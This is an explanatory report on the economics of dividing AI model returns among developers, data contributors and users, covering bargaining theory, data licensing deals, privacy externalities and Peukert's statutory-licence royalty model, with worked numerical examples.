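# How the returns from AI models are divided between developers, data contributors and users

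## The parties, what they contribute and what there is to divide

Large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from examples how to write, program, draw and answer questions. Novelists, reporters, programmers, photographers and members of online forums made most of these examples for their own reasons, usually before anyone thought of selling them to an AI company. Paid experts and chatbot customers supply more. The companies that train the models earn money by selling access to them, and users get help that is often worth more to them than the price. Economics and law both affect how these returns are divided, which has become a practical question since about 2023, as developers began to sign licensing deals and rights holders began to sue.

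### Who takes part

A model developer, or lab, is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Much of a developer's spending goes on computing, and so to the makers of specialised chips, above all Nvidia, and the cloud companies that rent out data centres full of them. The roles overlap. Google trains models, rents out computing and runs the search engine through which many publishers reach their readers.

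Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, express what these parties jointly produce as Y = f(K, L, D, A), where Y is output, K is capital (including computers), L is labour, D is data and A is technology. They do not specify the form of f. They argue that data should be a separate term because economists usually include it in one of the others, which makes its contribution hard to measure.

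Data contributors differ a good deal in what they can ask for. Some, such as authors, illustrators, musicians and news publishers, own rights and earn their living from them. Others post without pay, answering programming questions or arguing about films, and have often given the platform a broad licence to reuse what they write by accepting its terms of service. On its help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI tells people who join open forums or write public blogs that it may train on what they post.

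Aggregators, companies that hold and sell data made by many others, sit between contributors and developers. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, describe a chain in which "generators" make data, aggregators collect it, "transformers" turn it into a model and "monetizers" sell the result. Their aggregators include Reddit, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the image library Shutterstock, each of which can license a vast collection in one contract. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that individual contributors fall below the minimum size at which labs will deal, so aggregators often collect the payment for data that other people made.

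Unlike other data contributors, hired annotators and experts agree a price before they produce anything. Platforms such as Scale AI take a fee and pay people to label or check data. Mercor finds specialists for labs and adds its own charge to their hourly rate.

Users benefit from the model, and their conversations can help to train the next one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange, in which the company gives a free or subsidised service and takes rights over data in return. The default setting matters because many people never change it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from 25 September 2025 Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless they opted out, whereas previously they had to opt in.

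### Where data enters a model

A model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. In pretraining, the developer has the model guess the next word of a text, compares the guess with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the next guess is slightly better. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, many facts and the conventions of many kinds of writing.

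The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), so the scale of that data is now partly public. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text includes Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, material from partners, and text that earlier OpenAI models generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists similar sources, plus physical texts that the company acquired.

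Later training turns the result into a usable assistant. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, this stage uses example responses to instructions, human judgements about which answers are better, and data for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Contractors make much of this material. OpenAI, for instance, worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work.

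AI systems can also use data after training. When a user asks about this morning's news, the system can search the web or a licensed archive, fetch a few pages and write its answer from them. People in the trade call this retrieval, grounding or inference, but a plainer name is answer-time use.

The stage at which a work is used affects payment mainly because it determines whether anyone can tell whose work the product used. In pretraining, one article is a tiny part of trillions of tokens and shifts the weights only slightly. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of what they train on. This does not hold for all AI models, since researchers have got models to reproduce training text and images, as Jia and colleagues point out. For most works, though, nothing visible links an answer to its sources. When a lab commissions work, the contract records who supplied it. When a system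 fetches an article to answer a question, nobody commissioned the article, but the system can log which page it fetched and how often.

That log makes payment by use practical. Digiday's *WTF is AI 'grounding' licensing* reports that deals for answer-time use tend to pay by usage, while training deals often pay a flat fee, and that the newspaper group Gannett signed a usage-based deal with the AI search company Perplexity. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes a marketplace that also pays publishers by usage and sends them reports on how AI products used their content.

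The law makes roughly the same distinction. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) examines collection, training and retrieval as separate points at which copying may occur. According to *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, a digest by the law firm Sidley, the Office thinks that retrieval which ends in a summary of someone's article has a weaker claim to fair use, the US defence that allows some copying without permission or payment.

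Publishers have reason to resist separating retrieval too neatly from training. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) argues that a model can write a fluent summary of fetched pages only because it trained on publishers' work, so a price for retrieval alone leaves publishers unpaid for the training. This is a persuasive account of where the value comes from, but in practice retrieval produces a count of uses, which pretraining does not.

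Contributors often cannot establish that a developer used their work. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish group that grades the EU summaries, reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a D+ for usefulness. A forum member can read all of that summary without learning whether the model trained on their posts. Forum members also cannot refuse crawling themselves. OpenAI designs its crawler to obey robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, but the site's owner writes that file.

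### What there is to divide

If a product is worth 10 to a user, sells for 4 and costs 3 to provide, its surplus, the total benefit above the cost, is 10 − 3 = 7. The user pays 4 for something worth 10, so 6 of the 7 is consumer surplus. The developer keeps the other 4 − 3 = 1. Value capture means the part of the surplus that one party keeps, so the developer captures a seventh. A different price changes the split but not the total. At a price of 8, the user would keep 2 and the developer 5.

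The 3 is a cost to the developer but income to somebody else. Suppose that 2 of it goes to a cloud company that spent only 1 on supplying the computing. The surplus along the whole chain is then 8, with 6 for the user, 1 for the developer and 1 for the cloud company. A developer can therefore have thin profits while returns elsewhere are large, and whether "nothing is left over" for contributors depends on whose costs one counts.

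Now suppose the product draws on a news archive. Without the archive, the product would be worth 9 to the user and cost the same, so the surplus would be 6 instead of 7. The difference of 1 is the archive's marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the total value when everything else is already in place. If the developer and the archive's owner fail to reach a deal, each falls back on an outside option. The developer can sell the product without the archive, and the owner can take whatever another buyer would pay, which may be nothing.

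The developer and the archive's owner may have less than 1 to share. If the price to the user stays at 4, the user gets all the extra value, and the developer has no reason to pay for the archive unless it also brings in more customers. If a second archive would do just as well, the marginal contribution of either one, given the other, falls to 0, although the product would be worse with neither.

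### Why data is hard to sell

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the examples of a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time. Data is non-rival because any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at once without using them up. The paper compares this to every car worker in the economy being able to use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

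Data owners may not share their data even when the gains from sharing can be large. Jones and Tonetti imagine software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. A program that learns from every hospital's images should do better than one that learns from a single network's, but each hospital may gain too little from selling its images widely to do so. Firms that fear competitors have a further reason to keep their data to themselves.

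Data is non-rival, but it goes stale, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts with oil. The paper cites an estimate that text for training language models has an effective half-life of roughly seven years, so a developer that has already copied the web still needs people to keep writing.

Copying data also costs almost nothing, which can drive down its price. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition between sellers drives the price of a good down to the cost of supplying one more unit. For information, that cost is close to zero, however much the first copy cost to make. For example, a reporter may spend a month on a story that anyone can copy in a second.

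This argument holds only if the seller cannot stop copies from getting out. That is often true, but Jones and Tonetti observe that owners can encrypt data and monitor who has it, which is harder to do with ideas because engineers take those with them when they change jobs. Hospital scans and a publisher's unreleased archive are easy to withhold, unlike a public blog. OpenAI says its partnerships may include access to non-public archives and metadata, but that it does not pursue partnerships solely for public data. In deals for non-public material, the developer is paying for access at least as much as for content.

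Owners who control access to their data can still have difficulty selling it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) pointed out that a buyer does not know what information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the modern version of Arrow's paradox the verification paradox and consider it especially acute for data, because a lab that inspects a full dataset gets a perfect copy. Buyers who cannot inspect a dataset will tend to offer the average value of similar data, which gives owners of unusually good data the least reason to sell.

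Arrow pointed out that a buyer can inspect information without acquiring it if the seller keeps legal rights over its use. Copyright provides some of these rights, although Arrow doubted that any law could make information fully ownable, since productive use reveals at least part of it. Jia and colleagues propose using a sample, with the developer training a small model on a fraction of a dataset and extrapolating to the whole. But a developer can collect a public web page, test it and train on it before the author knows there was a buyer.

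Arrow's analysis also implies that if copying is free, it is most efficient to give everyone access to existing information, since any price shuts someone out. But people must still be willing to produce new information. On this reasoning, low payment for text written years ago is mainly a question of fairness, while low payment for future reporting or forum answers may also reduce their supply.

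### What each kind of evidence can answer

Bargaining models and revenue-sharing formulas can calculate what data contributors could claim in theory, given each party's outside options and marginal contribution. Those figures must come from elsewhere, and calculating a fair share does not oblige anyone to pay it.

Researchers can test what data is worth to a model, for instance by leaving out a source, retraining the model and measuring the drop in performance. They measure performance as accuracy or as perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe converting such scores into prices as an unsolved research problem.

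The record of what contributors have received comes from contracts, company filings, settlements and surveys, and it is incomplete. Of 73 publicly announced data deals that Jia and colleagues collected, 57 had no disclosed amount. Even a complete record would show only prices, which depend on the law and the parties' alternatives as well as on how useful the data is. A low payment is therefore poor evidence that a model could have done without the data.

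## What bargaining theory predicts for single contributors and for groups

Useful data can sell for very little, because a negotiated price depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. Economists analyse this with bargaining theory, usually starting from a solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

### Nash's solution

Let V be the total that a lab and the owner of an archive can earn if they agree. Let d_L be the lab's outside option and d_O the owner's. The gain from agreeing is V − d_L − d_O, and each side gets its outside option plus a share of that gain:

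owner's payoff = d_O + β(V − d_L − d_O)

lab's payoff = d_L + (1 − β)(V − d_L − d_O)

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the owner's bargaining power. Nash argued for an equal split, β = ½, when the two sides differ only in their outside options. Later theorists let β vary and often interpret it as patience, because a publisher that needs cash this month will settle for less than one that can wait.

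An outside option raises a party's payoff from a deal even if that party never uses it. Suppose a lab earns $40 million without an archive and $70 million with it, and the archive's owner has no other use for it. The gain from a deal is $30 million, so an equal split gives the owner $15 million and leaves the lab with $55 million. If the owner could earn $10 million from a project that the deal rules out, the gain falls to $20 million, but the owner receives $20 million, which is the $10 million given up plus half the gain.

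### Two archives, one lab

Suppose instead that there are two archives. The lab earns 40 with neither, 70 with either one and 80 with both. Each owner negotiates alone, and both sides take the other owner's deal as given. If the talks with one owner fail, the lab still has the other archive and earns 70. Each archive therefore adds 80 − 70 = 10, and its owner gets half, or 5. If the two owners negotiate as a single seller and the talks fail, the lab earns only 40. Together the archives add 40, and the owners get half, which is 20 in total or 10 each. The lab pays twice as much for the same data because it loses more if the talks fail.

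Joint bargaining can also leave data owners worse off. Suppose one archive holds medical scans and the other holds the matching diagnoses, so that either alone adds nothing but the two together still bring the lab from 40 to 80. When the owners bargain separately, each archive adds 40 given a deal with the other owner, so each owner gets 20. If the owners merge, they bargain over that 40 only once and get 20 between them.

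| $ millions | Archives replace each other | Archives need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Lab earns with neither, one, both | 40, 70, 80 | 40, 40, 80 |
| Owners' total, bargaining separately | 10 | 40 |
| Owners' total, bargaining jointly | 20 | 20 |
| Lab keeps, if they bargain separately | 70 | 40 |
| Lab keeps, if they bargain jointly | 60 | 60 |

Data owners earn more by bargaining jointly when their datasets are substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other, and less when they are complements, meaning that the developer needs both. Horn and Wolinsky (1988) reached this result for labour in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*. They modelled one firm that must reach agreements with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise together. The groups form a joint union if the firm can substitute one for the other, and separate unions if it needs both.

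In the example, the price in one deal stays the same when the other fails. This is a strong assumption, because the remaining owner would notice that the lab has no other archive to turn to. If that owner can renegotiate, then in the first case the owner would get 15 and the lab 55. When both deals succeed, each payment p must equal the lab's gain from the second deal, 80 − 2p − 55, so p ≈ 8.3 and the two owners get 16.7 in total. The same steps give a total of 26.7 in the second case. These are also the payments under the Shapley value, a sharing rule discussed later in this report. Owners of substitutes still gain from bargaining jointly and owners of complements still lose, but both effects are smaller.

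Separate bargaining over complements can also prevent a deal. If β were 0.6, each owner in the second case would claim 24, for a total of 48, but the data adds only 40, so the lab would do better to sign nothing. In a related problem, the Cournot effect, separate sellers of complementary goods each charge too much, and buyers pay more in total than a single seller would charge. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* describes a model that avoids this problem, in which sellers first offer schedules of prices and quantities and then bargain with each buyer. Output in the model is the same as if one firm had sold everything as a bundle.

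Competition between labs can also change the incentives to bargain as a group. *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) models two competing firms that each bargain with suppliers, and finds that the incentives to merge differ significantly from those in a market where nobody bargains over input prices. It also concludes that suppliers to competing firms always gain by merging. *Upstream Horizontal Mergers, Bargaining, Vertical Contracts* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2005) disputes this second conclusion, finding that suppliers do better apart when the parties negotiate a fixed fee plus a price per unit, instead of a unit price alone. Data deals include both flat fees and payment by usage, so whether publishers should pool their claims may depend partly on the kind of contract they expect to sign.

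A joint seller may not pass its gains on to the people it sells for. Reddit, for example, bargains over everything its users have posted, so it has a stronger position, like the merged archives. But a single user adds almost nothing to Reddit's collection, so by the same reasoning that user can claim almost nothing from Reddit.

### What else moves the split

A data owner who can sell to only one or two labs has a poor outside option. More buyers would help, but less than they help someone selling a house, because data is non-rival. The owner can license the same archive to several labs, and would get the second lab's money whether or not the first one signs. Extra buyers therefore add to the owner's income, but they raise what a particular lab pays only if that lab wants exclusive rights or fears what a rival would do with the data.

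Diminishing returns weaken an individual's bargaining position much more than a group's. Jones and Tonetti fitted a curve to published image-recognition results and found that doubling the number of training images cuts the error rate by about 6 per cent. Their economic model uses the same kind of curve, with output proportional to the amount of data raised to a power η. They set η at 0.06, based mainly on what they call a casual guess that data accounts for no more than 5 per cent of GDP.

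Suppose a product worth $100 million uses data from a million people, follows this curve, and would be worth nothing without any data. Removing one person's data lowers its value by about $6. If each person bargains alone and splits that $6 equally with the developer, each gets about $3, or $3 million in total. If they bargain as a group, they get half of the full $100 million, or $50 each.

A partial group gains surprisingly little. If half of the million people withhold their data, the product loses only about 4 per cent of its value, and each member can claim about $4. Each can claim about $7 if 90 per cent join the group, and about $12 if 99 per cent do. Most of the gain comes when the last few members join. These figures are only illustrative, because they extend the curve far below the amounts of data it was fitted to. But whenever the last additions of data matter little, a lab can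 do without a large share of its contributors.

A lab may also be able to copy the data without permission. Suppose the lab in the earlier example can take both interchangeable archives from the open web, and expects to pay 4 in damages to the owners and 2 in legal fees. Without a deal, the lab then gets 80 − 6 = 74 instead of 40, and the owners get 4. A deal saves only the 2 in legal fees, so even if the owners bargain jointly, they get 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 20. The price now depends mainly on the expected damages and hardly at all on the value of the archives.

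An owner's bargaining power also depends on timing. Before training, an owner can threaten to keep the data out of the model. Afterwards the lab already has what it needed, and the owner can withhold only new material and the right to train again. An owner who accepts a one-off payment at that point is mostly selling a promise not to sue. Renewable licences would restore some of the threat. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) relies on this threat in its model of a content marketplace with its own image or text generator. In the model, a creator who leaves takes her training data with her, as when a renewable licence expires or her flow of new work stops, so the platform has to set prices that keep her. If the generator kept its quality after she left, her departure would cost the platform much less.

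Groups also have trouble holding together. Suppose the owners of the two substitute archives agree to bargain jointly, which should bring them 10 each, and the lab refuses to pay. If one owner then sells alone, that archive is worth 30 to the lab and its owner gets 15, more than the 10 from joint bargaining, because the other owner is still holding out. Outsiders can also benefit from a court ruling or a standard contract that the group paid to win. Vincent and colleagues, who want information producers to bargain collectively, mention free riding only in a footnote, although it may be the hardest obstacle for a group of any size. A later section describes how it has affected groups that tried to organise.

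### When other people's data gives yours away

A lab will not offer much for replaceable data, and contributors may also ask for less if refusing would no longer protect them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a platform and two users whose characteristics are almost perfectly correlated. The platform values what it can learn about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she sells. The platform then knows nearly everything about the second user, who gains almost nothing by refusing and will accept a price close to zero. Once the second user sells, her data reveals nearly everything about the first user, whose price also falls to nearly zero. This happens however much the second user values her privacy.

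Economists call such side effects on other people externalities. In the general version of the model, each user's data contains some random error, so it still adds a little to what the platform knows, and its price stays above zero. That price equals the user's valuation of privacy multiplied by the extra information that her own data reveals, given what others have already shared. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the case of two users who both value privacy at v and whose characteristics have a correlation of ρ. Buying data from one of them costs the platform v/2. Buying from both costs

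v(2 − ρ²)² / (4 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, this is about 0.44v, so the platform pays less for two people's data than for one person's. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2022) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm, which uses it to set prices. The intermediary earns most by removing identities, so that the firm learns about the market as a whole but cannot set a separate price for each person. The intermediary pays each consumer in proportion to what her data adds to everyone else's. As more consumers join, each payment falls towards zero and total payments never rise above a fixed ceiling, while the intermediary's profit grows in line with the number of consumers. If consumers are similar enough, total payments can fall, so that a large dataset costs less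 than a small one.

This result depends on everyone expecting everyone else to accept. If people might refuse together, the intermediary can divide and conquer by approaching them one by one, with each offer conditional on the earlier acceptances. The first person gets full compensation for the harm of sharing, and later ones get less and less. Bergemann and colleagues show that this costs more, but not much more. Their upper limit on total payments grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so going from a thousand consumers to a million less than doubles it.

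The effect weakens when people differ. If the intermediary sells data that identifies individuals, payments do not fall to zero, because nobody else can supply the information unique to each person. By the same reasoning, a specialist in a rare disease should be able to negotiate a higher payment than someone who posts film reviews.

Both models deal with personal data, where the harm is a loss of privacy or higher prices in shops. They apply to authors and artists only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. An illustrator who refuses to license her drawings still has to compete with an AI model trained on other illustrators' work. Her refusal prevents little of the harm, so she has little reason to insist on a high price. In Nash's terms, other people's decisions have worsened her outside option. Both models also assume that the buyer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, which gives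 it all the bargaining power and partly explains the very low prices. With β = ½, contributors would also get half of the gain from their data, but that gain is small too when there are many similar contributors.

### Who should own data

Individuals may sell their data too cheaply, but Jones and Tonetti still largely favor letting them sell it, because they worry mainly that too little data changes hands. Their model compares an economy in which firms own the data their customers generate with one in which the customers own it. In the model, firms hold data back for fear of competitors, whereas consumers weigh only the payment against their privacy.

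In the numerical example in Jones and Tonetti's 2019 working paper, an ideal planner would let other firms use 56 per cent of each firm's data. Consumers who own their data sell 49 per cent of it. Firms that own the data sell 13 per cent and use all the data on their own customers, which is more than the customers would like. Welfare, expressed as a fraction of consumption under the ideal plan, is 0.995 when consumers own the data, 0.925 when firms do, and 0.396 when the law forbids all sales. Jones and Tonetti chose the settings to illustrate the forces at work and warn against comparing the results with facts about the American economy. The ranking is fairly robust, however. Across the settings they tried, firm ownership came out ahead only when firms had little to fear from competitors and people cared a great deal about privacy, and then by less than 1 per cent.

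The consumer-ownership case supports paying contributors less strongly than it first appears. Data earns about 4.8 per cent of total output in this case, but firms know that their customers can sell the data each purchase generates, so they add about 4.8 per cent to their prices to recover the money. Consumers are better off mainly because more firms use the data, which makes the whole economy more productive, and hardly at all because firms give them a larger share.

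The result also requires ownership to matter. According to the Coase theorem, if people can trade freely, a resource ends up in the same use whoever owned it at the start. Jones and Tonetti assume that the theorem fails here because consumers cannot credibly promise to sell their data to only one firm. They also assume that a person loses privacy only through the use of her own data, not through data that similar people sell. Acemoglu and colleagues reject this privacy assumption, and so they find too much sharing where Jones and Tonetti find too little. Both problems could occur together for language models. A hospital may withhold scans that would help every diagnostic tool, while forum users give away posts that make everyone else's posts less valuable.

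### Selling to a competitor

A newspaper that licenses its archive to a chatbot company may be helping that company compete for the newspaper's readers. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models this as a two-step game. A content firm first decides what fraction α of its data to share with an AI company. The AI company then decides how much data x to buy from hired experts, at a cost of c per unit, with α + x at most 1. Users go to the content firm only if the AI company lacks what they want, so the firm keeps a share (1 − α)(1 − x) of them. Each side earns money from its users, and the AI company pays the firm a price m for each unit of data it shares. If m is negative, the firm pays the AI company to take its data.

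In some cases the firm gains from paying the AI company to take part of its data, because the AI company then has no reason to copy the rest. Suppose each side earns 1 if it attracts all users, buying all the data from experts costs 0.32, and m = −0.1. If the firm shares nothing, the AI company buys everything from experts and takes all the users, so the firm gets 0 and the AI company gets 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. If the firm shares 68 per cent of its data, the AI company can buy only the remaining 32 per cent from experts. That would cost it 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10, and win it about 10 per cent of all users, worth the same amount, so it buys nothing from them. The firm keeps 32 per cent of the users, pays the AI company 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.068, and ends with about 0.25 instead of 0. The AI company ends with about 0.75 instead of 0.68.

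Taitler and colleagues take the price as given and leave bargaining over it to future work, but Nash's formula is easy to apply to the example. The outside options are 0 for the firm and 0.68 for the AI company. Sharing 68 per cent of the data brings their joint total to 1, because nobody pays the experts, so the gain is 0.32, and each side gets half of it, 0.16. The firm already earns 0.32 from its remaining users, so it would have to hand over 0.16 to the AI company, which is more than in the original example. If the firm charged any positive price for the data, the AI company would do better to refuse and hire the experts.

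In this model, the firm is in a weak position because the experts can replace everything it has. When the two sources overlap less, Taitler and colleagues find prices above zero that leave both sides better off than no deal. A publisher with reporting that no hired expert could reproduce in time would therefore be in a much stronger position. The model includes only one firm and one AI company, each fully informed about the other, and obliges the AI company to take whatever the firm offers.

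### Numbers the models take as given

The 40, 70 and 80 in the archive example are invented. In a real negotiation, the lab knows much more about such figures than the owner does, and even the lab may not know what it would have earned without one particular source. Nash's solution assumes that both sides know the stakes and always reach an agreement when there is something to gain, so it cannot explain why some publishers sign while others sue. One obvious possibility is that the two sides make different guesses about the stakes or about how a court would rule.

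Bargaining power is also hard to infer from observed prices. Suppose a lab pays each of two archives 5. Two replaceable archives would get that price by bargaining separately with β = ½ or jointly with β = ¼. In the first case the owners could double their income by joining forces, and in the second they already bargain jointly. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the lab would have earned with only one of the archives, which can't be inferred from the price.

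## What economic models say about rules for paying creators

Governments can change the outcome of these negotiations by deciding whether a developer needs permission to train on protected works, or they can replace the negotiations by setting a price themselves. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study requested by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, gives a detailed comparison of such rules and recommends a statutory licence. Under this licence, every developer may train on every work and pays a royalty at a rate set by an independent authority. Paying for existing works cannot increase their number, so in Peukert's model royalties are worthwhile only if they keep people making new ones.

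### How Peukert's model works

Peukert measures the value of an AI service by A, the most that its keenest user would pay:

A = σ^γ × D_S × μ^m, where μ = D_f / (λD_S), but never more than 1

D_S is the stock of existing works, and σ is coverage, the share of that stock that developers may use. D_f is the flow of new works each period, and λ is the share of the stock that goes out of date each period. The ratio μ measures freshness. It equals 1 when new works fully replace those that have gone out of date, and further new works add nothing.

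The exponents γ and m determine how much gaps and staleness lower A. With Peukert's γ of 2.88, leaving out a tenth of all works lowers A by 26 per cent. Based on uploads to the photo site Unsplash, Peukert also assumes that creators who receive nothing from AI produce 21 per cent fewer new works (a later section covers such studies). With m at 0.5, this drop in new works lowers A by 11 per cent.

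Users buy a quantity Q at a price p = A − BQ, where B is the slope of demand. The developer pays creators a share r of its sales. The parameter κ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly developers compete, and

p = A(1 − κ) / (1 − κr)

Q = (A/B) × κ(1 − r) / (1 − κr)

Rearranging the price formula gives p = (1 − κ)A + κ(rp). Developers charge what they would have charged without a royalty, plus a fraction κ of the royalty on each sale.

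A collecting society, a body that licenses many owners' works together, gathers the royalties rpQ and keeps a share τ for its running costs, so creators get F = (1 − τ)rpQ. Peukert sets τ at 10 per cent, the average for 19 European collecting societies. Producing D_f works costs φD_f^ψ, and the fund has to cover only the extra cost of bringing the flow back up to λD_S. The best royalty rate is about the lowest that covers this cost, since a higher rate raises prices without improving the AI.

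### Who pays the royalty

Peukert concludes that end users, rather than AI companies, pay most of the cost. We can test this with a small example in which A and B equal 1, the quality of the AI stays fixed, overheads are ignored, and r rises from 0 to 0.1.

| | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, before and after | 0.500, 0.526 | 0.100, 0.110 |
| Change for users | −0.013 | −0.009 |
| Change for the developer | −0.026 | −0.002 |
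| Change for creators | +0.025 | +0.010 |

When competition is weak (κ = 0.5), the developer bears two thirds of the royalty's cost. When it is strong (κ = 0.9), users bear about four fifths. The royalty reduces consumer surplus and the developer's income by the same percentage, about 10 per cent in the first case and 2 per cent in the second, so most of the cost falls on whichever side was getting more to begin with. Users' share of the cost is κ/(2 − κ), which is above half only if κ is above two thirds.

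Peukert sets κ at 0.988, so users bear 98 per cent. This value is based on estimates that American users gain about $97 billion a year from AI and that developers earn about $2.25 billion from them. Elsewhere the study puts the industry's revenue at $7 billion, which would make users' share about 93 per cent. The claim holds on either figure, but it would weaken if developers' revenue grew faster than the benefit to users.

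The formula may also exaggerate how much of a royalty developers pass on. At κ = 0.5, the price without a royalty is 0.5, which is what a monopolist would charge. If a monopolist has no costs per user and keeps 90 per cent of its revenue after the royalty, its best price is still 0.5, which leaves it 0.225. Under the formula, it would raise its price and end up with 0.224. Real developers pay for computing each time someone uses the model, which gives them a reason to pass on part of the royalty, but perhaps less than the formula assumes.

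Most large developers are American, so a European government might give their losses less weight. Peukert argues that the case for European royalties weakens if foreign developers face little competition. In the example, however, users and creators together gain more when the developer has more market power, because it then pays more of the cost of the royalties. Their gain is 0.012 when κ is 0.5 and 0.001 when κ is 0.9.

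### The ranking of four rules

Peukert compares four rules using figures for the United States. Total surplus here means the gains to users, developers and creators, minus the costs of extra creation and administration.

| Rule | Works developers may use | Payment to creators | Total surplus, $ billions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | All | Royalty at a regulated rate | 98.8 |
| Opt-in licensing, equal bargaining power | Those whose owners agree | Negotiated royalty | 84.6 |
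| Free exception | All | None | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | All except those withdrawn | None | 73.9 |

The free exception does badly because surplus depends on A², so an 11 per cent fall in A removes 21 per cent of the total. An opt-out does even worse because it shrinks the stock without paying for anything new. Peukert notes that the opt-out resembles the EU's current rule for commercial text and data mining.

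Under the statutory licence, users gain $96.7 billion and developers $2.3 billion. Creators receive about $2.2 billion, but almost all of it covers the cost of producing the additional works, leaving them $3 million. Under opt-in licensing, users gain $54.9 billion, developers $1.3 billion and creators $32.2 billion after costs. Creators therefore have a strong reason to oppose the statutory licence that Peukert recommends, even though its purpose is to keep them working.

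The ideal royalty, which Peukert calls modest, is about half of sales. Overheads of $243 million, at 10 per cent of royalties, imply royalties of about $2.4 billion, slightly more than developers keep. This roughly doubles the price of AI. The same calculation for opt-in licensing gives a royalty of about 97 per cent of sales.

In Peukert's model, opt-in licensing loses because of the high price to users. Peukert instead stresses that developers would struggle to clear rights with millions of owners and would end up with an unrepresentative collection. Only about 7 in 10,000 rights holders in LAION, a large image dataset, had actively opted in. But the model's formulas reproduce the reported results for opt-in only if nearly every work is available, because such high royalties persuade almost everyone to join. In the terms of the previous section, Peukert has modelled creators who bargain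 as one group, and individuals who negotiated alone would get far less.

The gap between the top two rules is also smaller than reported. The three groups' gains under opt-in licensing add up to $88.4 billion, but the published total is $3.8 billion lower. That difference is exactly the overhead, which already seems to have been deducted from the creators' gains. Deducting it only once cuts the statutory licence's lead from $14 billion to about $11 billion.

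### What could overturn it

According to Peukert, the licence loses its advantage if overheads are high, developers face little competition or new works are expensive to produce. The best royalty may then be close to zero. Peukert also assumes that royalties do not affect technical progress, but accepts that a near-zero royalty would be best if royalties strongly discouraged developers from innovating.

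The free exception would do as well as the licence if the freshness exponent m were about 0.05 instead of 0.5, or if restoring the flow of new works cost about $18 billion a year instead of $2.2 billion. Those margins are wide, but the $2.2 billion has little empirical basis. The model sets the stock of works at about 400 units, the same number as the top of users' demand curve, and prices each new unit at $1.64, based on an estimate of the cost of producing a song. Peukert warns that the figures are illustrations and should not be read as policy advice.

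The fund in the model also pays only for works that would otherwise not exist, which no real fund could identify. Paying for every new work at the same rate would take nearly five times as much money and raise the royalty to about 84 per cent of sales. Total surplus would fall by only about $1 billion, because most of the extra money is a transfer from users to creators.

An authority that had to guess the best royalty rate should err on the high side. With the parameter values Peukert uses, a royalty ten percentage points above the best rate costs society about $0.15 billion a year, while one ten points below it costs about $7 billion because new works go unfunded.

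The calculation leaves out some objections to a statutory licence. Owners would lose the right to refuse use of their work, even if they object to AI on principle. Peukert replies that an owner who withdraws a work ignores the loss to everyone who uses the model. Publishers might also keep much of the money, and Peukert cites evidence that they have often benefited more from copyright than most artists have.

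### Why ownership may not be enough

Peukert worries that owners would charge too much. Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, worry that a powerful buyer would pay too little. They treat each creator's work as an attempt at the best answer X to a user's question:

s_i = X + β_iη + ε_i

Here η is a trend or prejudice that many creators share, and β_i is how closely creator i follows it. The creator's own error, ε_i, has variance 1/h_i, so it shrinks with effort h_i, which costs the creator ch_i²/2. A single AI firm offers each creator a price per unit of effort, combines all the work into one estimate of X, and earns revenue equal to the estimate's precision, K.

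If the firm can take the work for free, the price is zero and creators make no effort. This extreme result follows from the assumption that creators have no other customers. Peukert's figure of 21 per cent is more realistic for creators who also sell to the public or work for pleasure.

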